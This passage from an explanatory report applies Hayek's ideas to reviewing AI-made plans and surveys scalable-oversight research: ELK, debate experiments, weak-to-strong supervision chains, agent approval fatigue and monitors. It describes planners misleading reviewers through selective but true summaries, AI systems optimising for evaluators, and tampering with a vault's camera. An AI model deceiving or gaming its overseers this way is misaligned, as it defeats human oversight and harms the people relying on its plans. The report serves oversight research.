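Gaus had two good replies. First, people react to a reform, so restoring the old law may not restore the old situation. For example, builders who left a city when it introduced a rent ceiling may not come back when the ceiling ends. Second, a policy that succeeds in a trial in one place may not work elsewhere. Gaus quotes Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, who point out that a trial shows only that a policy worked where researchers tested it. Hayek had made a similar point in 1973, when he wrote that an experiment can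 show only whether a new measure fits into a given framework.

These are reasons to run trials in several places and to be careful about what we conclude from them. Trials can still be useful, because few real policies behave like Gaus's random graph. For example, after the United States took lead out of petrol and household paint, the average lead level in young children's blood fell by more than 90%. Gaus accepted that people can have enough control when they care about only one outcome, but he thought problems arise when they want to improve many things at once.

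He also thought societies were becoming more tightly connected, and compared them to jet engines, which began with one moving part and now have more than 22,000. But engineers kept improving the engines as they became more complex, and tested them on the ground before putting them on passenger planes. A system can be very complex and still allow people to learn from tests.

### Gaus's alternative

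In *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), Gaus responds to three of Hayek's worries. Hayek feared that a large, diverse society conflicts with people's deepest moral instincts, that nobody understands its rules well enough to justify them, and that nobody can govern it (Gaus's list, quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2022).

According to the Niskanen Center's *Can Open Societies Survive*, Gaus agreed that nobody can steer a whole society towards a chosen goal, but he thought smaller groups could govern themselves. He drew on the work of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. In a fishing village whose catch is collapsing, people agree on the problem and roughly how to solve it, and they will put up with some side effects. Other villages can then copy what works, and larger organisations can help spread the news.

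The side effects may fall on people who never agreed to them, such as the fishermen in the next village. Gaus admitted this in 2019 and said that local groups would sometimes need general rules to settle their conflicts.

Gaus judged a society's possible rules by whether people with different values could each find their own good reasons to accept them. As a proof of concept, he built a computer model in which people disagree about which rule is best and differ in how much they mind compromising. Those who mind less give way to those who mind more, so a diverse group can sometimes reach agreement more easily than a uniform one. This approach helps because nobody has to calculate all the effects of a rule. But people may accept a harmful rule because they can't see the harm, which was Hayek's worry about restrictions.

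### From AI law to AI plans

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses Hayek's argument to oppose new laws for AI. Many American states have passed laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos). Dickinson accepts that such a law may stop some deceptive political adverts, but points out that fear of being sued may also stop people from publishing good political parody. Nobody knows which effect is larger. He thinks legislators who act anyway turn their guesses into rules that are hard to repeal. He would rather let courts apply existing law on fraud, defamation and negligence, though he denies that he is defending the status quo.

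But if nobody knows whether a deepfake law does more good than harm, we also don't know that a country is better off without one. Dickinson himself relies on the ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which Congress passed in 1938 partly because existing law left gaps. Courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed, which helps little if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. His worry about outdated laws is reasonable, but legislators could partly address it by giving new laws an expiry date.

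Hayek's argument also applies to people who review plans made by AI systems. A planner that looks for ways to achieve certain benefits can list those benefits in detail, but it may leave out a business that nobody starts because the plan has given the building to someone else. Reviewers who compare the listed benefits with the listed losses will then approve too many plans, even if both lists are accurate. They could ask the planner to estimate the total value of what its plan would prevent, just as the council could subtract an average hidden loss, but they would have trouble checking the estimate.

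The same bias can make reviewers too cautious. If a medicines regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can complain, but if it delays a good one, the families of patients who die waiting may never know that the drug could have saved them. Reviewers who see a vivid list of a plan's risks and only a vague account of its benefits are likely to reject plans they should approve.

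## When is a pattern-level summary enough to judge a plan?

Reviewers can avoid some of these mistakes if they know how much detail a plan's description needs before they can rely on it. A pattern-level summary states the kinds of outcome a plan will and will not produce, and under what conditions, but leaves out particular events. For example, the summary of a flood-defence plan might be that no house in the valley will flood as long as the river stays below six metres. It would not include which gates will close and when.

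Hayek did not write about this kind of review, and nobody seems to have applied his pattern predictions to it. Sunstein's argument about the limits of AI prediction draws on Hayek's 1964 essay, according to The Regulatory Review. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) applies Hayek's 1945 essay to ethical decisions in software development. Neither covers when someone can approve a plan from its pattern alone, so the test below is this report's own application of Hayek's theory.

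### Comparing two sets of outcomes

Let S be the set of outcomes that a summary allows, and U the set of outcomes that the reviewer would refuse. If the summary is true, the actual outcome will be in S.

- If S and U do not overlap, the reviewer can approve the plan, because it cannot produce anything she would refuse.
- If S lies wholly in U, she can reject the plan, because she would refuse everything it can produce.
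- If S lies partly in U, the summary does not settle the matter.

U should include outcomes that are worse than going without the plan, as well as disasters. A reviewer who includes only dangerous outcomes will approve plans that are harmless but useless. *SafeInferCom* (2026), a method for checking robots' plans, separates plans that are unsafe from plans that are safe but miss their goal. When the reviewer compares an outcome with going without the plan, she should count what the plan would prevent, which Hayek thought people tend to overlook.

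Computer scientists use nearly the same test on software. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* describes the method, which he helped to invent. Engineers mark out a "forbidden zone" of states that a program must never reach. No tool can work out everything that every program might do, so the checker uses a larger, simpler set that is certain to include everything the program might do. If this set doesn't overlap the forbidden zone, the program is safe. If they do overlap, the program may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states it would never reach. Cousot calls that case a false alarm.

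Suppose a program divides 10 litres of fuel between two tanks, and the total must stay below 15. A simple summary is that each tank holds between 0 and 10 litres. This allows a total of 20, so an engineer who sees only this summary can't approve the program. If she learns that the two amounts always add up to 10, she can approve it, although she still doesn't know how much each tank holds.

For this to work, S must include everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. Testers run a program in only some of the situations it might face, so, as Cousot points out, they may miss the one that causes an error. Similarly, a planner that reports the results of 100 simulations has described only part of what its plan might do.

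How much detail a summary needs depends on what would make the reviewer reject a plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes a similar point about AI systems with safety guarantees. Each system needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that compares the two. The model can be incomplete, and how much detail it needs depends partly on the specification.

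### Two hundred hospitals

Suppose an AI system plans a week's drug deliveries for 200 hospitals. Each hospital has placed 50 orders, for a total of 10,000. The system's summary is that 2% of the orders will go unmet.

That is 200 unmet orders. Each hospital might miss one, which would be a nuisance, or four hospitals might miss all 50 of theirs and have to send patients away. If the reviewer would refuse any outcome in which a hospital misses more than 5 orders, she can't judge the plan from the summary alone. If she would refuse any plan that leaves more than 150 orders unmet in total, she can reject this one without knowing which hospitals are affected.

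Now the planner adds that no hospital will miss more than 10% of its orders. Each hospital can then miss at most 5 orders, so the 200 unmet orders must be spread across at least 200/5 = 40 hospitals.

| Summary | Most that one hospital could miss | Fewest hospitals affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of orders go unmet | 50 | 4 |
| 2% go unmet, and no hospital misses more than 10% | 5 | 40 |

The reviewer who worried about single hospitals can now approve the plan if she has no other objections. She has learned how the unmet orders relate to one another, which an average leaves out. She still doesn't know which orders will fail or where.

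A complete list of the unmet orders would contain about 1,400 bits of information, enough to identify 200 orders out of 10,000. If every list were equally likely, the limit of 5 per hospital would provide only about 0.13 bits, because about 91% of the lists meet it anyway. A statement with very little empirical content can therefore settle the question if it rules out the outcomes the reviewer needs to exclude. The reviewer still needs the planner to guarantee the limit, because real shortages are rarely random. If a depot closes, every hospital it serves may go short at once.

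To find out what is missing from a summary, she can ask the planner for an outcome that the summary allows but she would refuse. It might answer that four hospitals could receive nothing. She then asks whether the plan could lead to this. If so, she has a reason to reject the plan. If not, the planner has to name the fact that prevents it, for example that the depots set aside enough stock for 45 orders per hospital before they fill any others. That fact goes into the summary, and she asks again. Some programs that check other programs work in a similar way.

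This process may end without an answer. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes an AI planner that commits to a plan only if a verifier passes it. The verifier never accepts a false conclusion, but it can fail to recognise a true one, and the system then gathers more facts or rejects the plan. The paper treats an unnecessary rejection only as a loss of efficiency. In hospitals it is more serious, because patients have to wait while the reviewer asks more questions.

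### Harms that nobody listed

The summary covers only the orders of 200 hospitals. The planner could fill those orders by emptying the stores of nearby care homes, or by making drivers work 18 hours a day, and the summary would still be accurate. Strictly speaking, such outcomes are in both S and U, so the reviewer should not have approved the plan. She approved it because she didn't think of them.

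People who know about a harm may not report it, either. Gogoll gives the example of a developer who knows that a program keeps data for 72 hours after someone deletes it. He sees this as a technical trade-off and doesn't realize it might matter for privacy. Gogoll argues that prices gather dispersed knowledge about scarcity, but that nothing similar gathers facts that matter ethically. An AI planner could have all the facts and still leave out an important one if nobody had told it what people care about.

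Reviewers can partly solve this by listing what a plan may change instead of what it may not. They could require that nobody outside the 200 hospitals receives less than in the previous month. This protects the care homes even if no reviewer thought of them, but it can't cover effects that the planner fails to foresee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges the same limit in "informed oversight", which aims to let overseers know everything the AI system knows. If the system designs a new compound and doesn't realise that it is destructive, its overseers won't learn this from the system.

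### Rare disasters

The planner's 2% might also be an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a plan depends on a single computer system, so that it has a 98% chance of delivering everything and a 2% chance of delivering nothing. The expected number of unmet orders is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, the same as for a plan that misses exactly 200 orders every week.

A guaranteed limit of 5 missed orders per hospital would rule this out, but hardly any planner can guarantee that, since an earthquake could stop every van. If the reviewer insists on a guarantee, she will approve almost nothing. She might instead accept a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per week that any hospital misses more than 5 orders. S and U would then be sets of possible risks instead of outcomes.

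*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) proposes judging AI systems in roughly this way, using simulations that show the whole spread of outcomes, including the extremes. It treats human approval as part of the system to be tested and does not assume that a person in the loop makes the system safe.

A risk this small is very hard to check by experience. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, someone would have to watch about 30,000 weeks of deliveries, or more than 570 years, without a failure. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that one successful run of an AI agent may reveal little about rare failures. Simulations are much faster, but they can miss disasters that their designers didn't imagine.

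### Two plans with the same summary

Many different plans can fit one summary. Suppose a fixed plan leaves the same 40 hospitals 5 orders short every week, and a rotating plan moves the shortage around so that each hospital goes short one week in five. The two plans have the same summary in any single week. After 50 weeks, the fixed plan has left each of those 40 hospitals 250 orders short and the others fully supplied, whereas the rotating plan has left every hospital 50 orders short.

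If the reviewer would accept any outcome in S for one week, it doesn't matter to her which of the two she gets. But if she approves the same summary every week, the planner can favour some hospitals over others all year. For a permanent arrangement, she needs a summary of the whole year or a rule that takes the choice away from the planner, such as a lottery.

The reviewer's decision may depend only on the pattern, but a hospital pharmacist can't find substitutes without knowing which 5 orders won't arrive. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people who give an AI system its authority from the people it affects, who need notice, a way to object and a remedy. So even if a summary is enough to approve the plan, someone still has to tell the people affected what will happen to them.

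### Conditions and theories

Suppose the planner's figures hold only if both of its depots stay open. If one closes, the summary no longer rules out any outcome, so the reviewer also needs to know what will happen in that case. The plan may even undermine the conditions its figures depend on. For example, hospitals that hear about unmet orders may start to order more than they need.

Software can check some conditions just before an action that depends on them. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a controller that carries out an irreversible action only after confirming every condition for it. The paper proves that this works for any planner, however bad, provided the sensors are accurate and the actions affect only what the model predicts. A delivery system could follow a similar rule and hold back the last reserve of a drug until the next shipment is in the warehouse.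 The reviewer would then rely on a rule she can read rather than a forecast of when the shipment will arrive.

Such guards can work well. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) discusses RoboGuard, which checks robots' plans against safety rules. When attackers tried to trick the robots' AI, RoboGuard cut the rate at which unsafe plans went ahead from over 92% to below 3%. But the guarantees from such methods are only as good as the rules and the model of the system, and people make mistakes when writing the rules.

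The 2% figure also depends on a forecast of what the depots will receive, and the planner may base that forecast on patterns no person can follow. The reviewer can look at the planner's record instead. If its limits held in each of the past 100 weeks, she has good reason to trust them in an ordinary week, but much less reason in the first week of an epidemic.

People can sometimes make a reliable pattern prediction about a superhuman planner they don't understand. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of the chess program Stockfish. Ordinary players can easily predict that it will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. This prediction is reliable because Stockfish has won a huge number of games and everyone knows it aims to win. If reviewers are unsure what a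 planner aims for, they can conclude only that it will probably succeed at something.

A second AI system could check the planner's theory, but it may miss the same errors. Suppose each system misses 10% of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same errors because they learned from the same data, 10% still get past both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that people who use AI to verify AI can gain false confidence in this way.

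### A planner that chooses what to report

A planner can also mislead a reviewer without telling her anything false. Suppose that one of each hospital's 50 orders is for insulin, and that the 200 unmet orders are all the insulin orders. The plan fits the better summary, since only 2% of orders go unmet and no hospital has more than one unmet order, but no hospital receives any insulin.

An honest planner might leave something out of a summary by accident. But developers often train AI systems on human approval, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that this makes the system optimise for the evaluator. Small gaps in a review then matter much more. If the reviewer's questions catch 99% of bad plans and the planner considers 1,000 bad plans, about 10 will pass, and the planner can choose which of those to show her.

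Reviewers should therefore choose the questions themselves. Asking how much insulin will arrive closes this gap, provided the planner answers truthfully.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined how to get true answers from an AI system that knows more than the people who question it. "Latent" knowledge is what the system knows but its overseers can't observe.

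"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI model predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions by the machinery. A search program then looks for a sequence whose predicted video people will like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. But some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or would tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

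The video is like a summary that fits both a safe diamond and a stolen one. The model must, in some sense, contain information about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part of the model that learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it on situations simple enough for them to know the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

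Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" reports the model's information about the vault. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever people can tell what happened. But if a theft is clever enough to fool people, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator even has an advantage over the direct translator, because it copies those mistakes.

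Better training examples may not solve the problem. Someone could secretly tamper with the vault and record what really happened, so that the training data would include tricks that fool other people. But the reporter could learn to imitate a very careful person who checks for every trick a human might invent. It would do well in training and still be wrong about tricks that no human could think of.

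In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but it could describe a way for each of the main approaches to fail.

One proposal is that developers penalise reporters whose answers jump when little has changed inside the model. In its example, a thief puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator then suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator still answers "stolen". ARC replied that the model might store facts as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

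ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so these counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the approach ARC later turned to, which is to detect when the model predicts a diamond on camera for a different reason than usual.

The problem is still unsolved in 2026, but researchers understand better why. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training method that depends only on feedback about a system's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system. This holds even if all the feedback is correct, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, any system that earns as much reward as possible will give the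 answers the evaluator believes, whether or not they are honest.

The title sounds more final than the result, since the theorem shows that training may produce a dishonest system but not how likely this is. The theorem also assumes that training does not tend to favour honest systems over equally capable dishonest ones, though real training might. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether feedback based on a system's internal workings, as well as its answers, could help.

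Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it, and many of their techniques for uncovering it beat simple baselines. But Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that the hidden knowledge in earlier test models was often too easy to uncover for success to prove much, and built a harder test.

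*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, and later asking it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might work, but nobody has an ideal evaluator to train it with, so the model would still have to generalise beyond anything people can check.

An easier option for the reviewer of the hospital plan is to let the hospitals count the boxes that arrive. Christiano and colleagues approve of using many independent sensors, including people who visit the vault, but don't want to depend on them because a capable enough system might deceive or disable them all. That worry is serious for a system with wide powers, but much less so if the planner only assigns stock and vans and can't alter the hospitals' own records.

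### Which plans pass?

Once questions about insulin, care homes and drivers are added, the reviewer can approve the delivery plan for fairly ordinary reasons. She can write down most of what she would refuse. Software can enforce the limit per hospital as long as there is enough stock, and the hospitals will know within days if it fails. Staff can then send emergency supplies and go back to the old system.

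Many plans for bus timetables, road repairs or warehouse stocks are similar. Zhu and Cai recommend giving AI systems more authority only where there is evidence that people can limit what the systems do, detect failures and recover from them safely. Under these conditions a mistaken approval does less damage, which matters because no summary can rule out every harm.

For other plans, a pattern-level summary isn't enough because people care about the particular events. Suppose a planner decides which patients receive donated livers, and its summary is that 95% will go to the patients who would benefit most. That could be true even if a hospital director's friend jumped the queue. A reviewer could approve a rule for ranking patients, but she would have to see the rule itself, and patients would still need a way to challenge how the planner applied it to them.

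Plans can also fail when the summary has the right content but nobody can find out in time whether it is true. Suppose a planner proposes releasing mosquitoes with an altered gene that spreads through the wild population. The planner predicts that malaria will fall by 90% and that no other species will decline by more than 5%. If reviewers knew this to be true, many would approve. But the prediction depends on a theory of how whole ecosystems respond, there is no record of similar releases to compare it with, and people might be unable to reverse the damage if it is wrong. A complete list of predicted events would not help, because it would come from the same theory. Even a small trial on one island would be risky, because the mosquitoes might spread beyond it.

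## How well do people judge AI work from partial information?

A reviewer can misread a summary or trust it too much, even when it contains everything she needs. Researchers study this problem under the name "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do or fully check herself. In most of their experiments, people (or sometimes weaker AI models in their place) see only part of the material and give a verdict, which the researchers compare with a known answer.

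### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The system summarised each passage of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. The people who trained it compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so they never had to read the whole book. Having them do so would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

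For the final test, the researchers took 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than the summaries from any single stage, because errors accumulate. If each of three rounds kept 90% of the important points, the final summary would keep only 73%.

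Some errors are easy to trace. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. A reader who doubts this can follow the summaries back to the passage. But Wu and colleagues also describe themes, such as a growing resentment, that build up through details too minor for a chapter summary. The final summary then leaves out the theme, and a reader has nothing to trace. Summaries of a city plan could omit an effect in the same way. If the plan removes a few benches in every district, no district's summary will mention them, but many older people may find it harder to walk to the shops.

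### One adviser or two

A reviewer who can't read the source could listen to a debate between two AI systems that have read it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The judges saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two AI debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from it, and a program marked the quotes that matched the text.

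The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In the final phase, 21 trained people made 953 judgments.

| Judges | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get at least 89% of such questions right, so the debates made up for most of what the human judges were missing. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. With a single adviser, judges' most common mistake was failing to get the key quotes when the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier experiment, where advisers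 obscured the relevant evidence.

The quotes mattered a great deal. AI judges did worse when debaters could give only arguments, and better when they could give only quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But random assignment makes the adviser look worse than it would be in practice, where an AI system would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right.

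In a more realistic test, the reviewer knows that the system is usually right. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant alone or people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less accurate on factual questions when they chatted for longer. They suggest that people may have answered what they knew and copied the assistant on the rest. This strategy helps only while people know things the AI system doesn't.

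Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI model was right about three of the four. People scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but their overall score implies that they answered incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

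In one study, arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong but didn't clearly raise the overall score. In a second study, people researched the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

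Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin and far below the 88% in the experiment with stories. The debaters in the story experiment had a text and a program that verified their quotes, while those in the 2026 study argued from general knowledge. The judges in the story experiment also had weeks of practice, while those in the 2026 study saw only one debate each, so the two studies can't show how much of the gap comes from the quotes.

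Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. This is a reason to have several reviewers vote on a plan before they talk about it.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models improved when they discussed a question, but panels of copies of one model did not. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

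### One critic may be enough

A full debate may be unnecessary if one good objection exposes the problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI model propose an answer, a critic of the same strength agree or disagree, and a weaker model decide whether the answer was right. They tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles.

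The critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of five model pairings, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement.

In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But anyone who wants to rely on a critic to review plans could first check whether it finds errors that the reviewer misses and whether the reviewer follows them up.

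### As the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the system under review becomes more capable than its supervisor. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every loss.

AI models played four games in which one model supervised another. In one game the supervisor judged a debate, and in another it looked for a flaw that the other model had hidden in a program. The researchers used the results to calculate how well supervision would work in a chain, where people trust a weak model to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every check does, so a chain of three checks that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time.

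At a 400-point gap in general ability, the best chains succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% with flawed programs, and 9.4% in a simulation where an AI system tries to escape. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The debate rate is only slightly better than a coin toss, which would pick the right side half the time.

These figures are rough because they depend on public ratings of chatbots and on artificial games. The differences between the games may be more informative. In debate, more capable supervisors did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In the game with flawed programs, extra ability helped the model under review more than its supervisor. A society that uses AI supervisors should therefore look for forms of review that favour the supervisor. Human reviewers don't become more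 capable with each new model, so the gap between them and the models they review will keep growing.

### Questions without an answer key

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers in advance. A plan to reorganise a city's clinics has no known right answer to check it against, because its effects depend on what people do afterwards. Debate works by bringing out information that at least one debater has, but perhaps neither debater knows how patients will react to the plan.

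Researchers can get closer to this situation by asking people to judge plans before the results exist. Katherine Milkman and colleagues did this in a 2021 study, though without AI planners or reviewers. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to make people exercise more, and the researchers tested them on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Outside judges failed to forecast which programmes would work best, even though the plans were simple and had one easily measured goal.

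### Approving what an agent does

People already approve AI plans when they use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing a program or booking a trip. Many agents ask for permission before each important action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, people had let the agent act without asking, because approving each action can mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

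These are reports of trouble, so they can't show how often approval works. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking each step.

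People can also review the whole plan before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people and everyday tasks such as booking flights. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, and the researchers varied how much people could change the plan and supervise its execution. People fixed some faulty plans and some execution errors, but in some tasks they made the plan worse. Taking part also did not make their trust match how well the agent had done.

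A high-level plan also leaves out decisions that the agent makes later. Suppose a researcher approves a plan to "compare the two models on the test questions". The plan doesn't mention blank answers, so reading it wouldn't prompt the researcher to ask how they will be scored. The agent has to decide that itself, and its choice can change which model scores higher.

People who read an agent's full record can still misjudge its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people who saw a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

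The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked an AI agent's work by running tests and looking at the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught many more defects on some tasks than on others.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the debate experiments. In one version of the debates about stories, the most confident 65% of verdicts were 94% accurate. One possible reason is that an opponent in a debate points out possible errors, while a reviewer has no reason to feel less sure about a defect that shows no sign.

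### Links from claims to evidence

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI monitors can find the decisions a person should check and the evidence for them. The researchers built three sets of 100 software tasks.

In the first set, they deleted requirements from a task's instructions, and the monitor had to notice that the finished program contained rules nobody had asked for. In the second, they changed what a program did in ways that its existing tests missed. The third used real conversations in which a user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor saw only the record from before the objection.

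The researchers also tested a way of organising the record, which they call an evidence-grounded behaviour graph. It groups pieces of the record by activity, such as a user's request with the agent's action and reply, and connects related activities. Each piece links to its source. Ordinary software builds the graph by fixed rules, so no AI model can invent evidence at that stage. The monitor then uses the graph to select what the user should check.

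The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of eight models in the study. All run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things and can't be compared between rows.

| What the score measures | Original record | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the deleted requirements | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Locating the lines of code that changed | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Citing at least one right piece of evidence about the disputed decision | 0.55 | 0.61 |

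The graph helped all eight models find evidence in all three sets, but it did not always help them interpret that evidence, and a few models became slightly worse at describing the decision. For three of the models, the average score for citing evidence about a disputed decision fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of the original records to 0.42 on the longest third, and the graph recovered about 0.11 of that loss.

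Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks. In one, the agent's score had improved only because the model's training included material from the data meant for checking it. Codex mentioned this only when it used the method. The five tasks were chosen as examples, without a controlled trial, and the study did not measure whether people made better decisions with the monitor's help.

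Even so, links to evidence have more experimental support than most other additions to a summary. In the experiment with stories, verified quotes made AI judges more accurate, and in this one, organised links helped monitors find what to check. In the plan to deliver drugs to 200 hospitals, each claim about insulin could link to a depot's stock record. A reviewer would still need someone to confirm that the record is right. She would also need to look for what the planner had left out, and monitors in this study missed many of the deleted requirements.

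### Stages and stopping rules

Carrying out a plan in stages can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a six-phase process for developing and using agents, in which a project must pass a check at each phase before it continues. They say nobody has tested the process yet. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend permission checks and ways to undo an agent's actions, also as design proposals. Zhu and Cai want agents to gain authority only as evidence accumulates, but they call this a heuristic, not an established law.

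Doctors have much more experience with stopping rules. In the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, more than 16,000 women took either a combined hormone therapy or a placebo. The researchers had set limits in advance for harmful effects. In 2002 they stopped this part about three years early because the number of breast cancers had passed the limit. Because the limit was already set, they could not easily talk themselves into continuing.

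A first stage has to be large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose a fault in the delivery plan affects one hospital in 20, at random. A trial in 10 hospitals has a 40% chance of including an affected one, while a trial in 50 has a 92% chance. The first stage also has to last long enough. San Francisco's rent control helped tenants right away, but its effect on the supply of housing took years to appear, so a six-month trial would have made the policy look better than it was.

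### Hard limits

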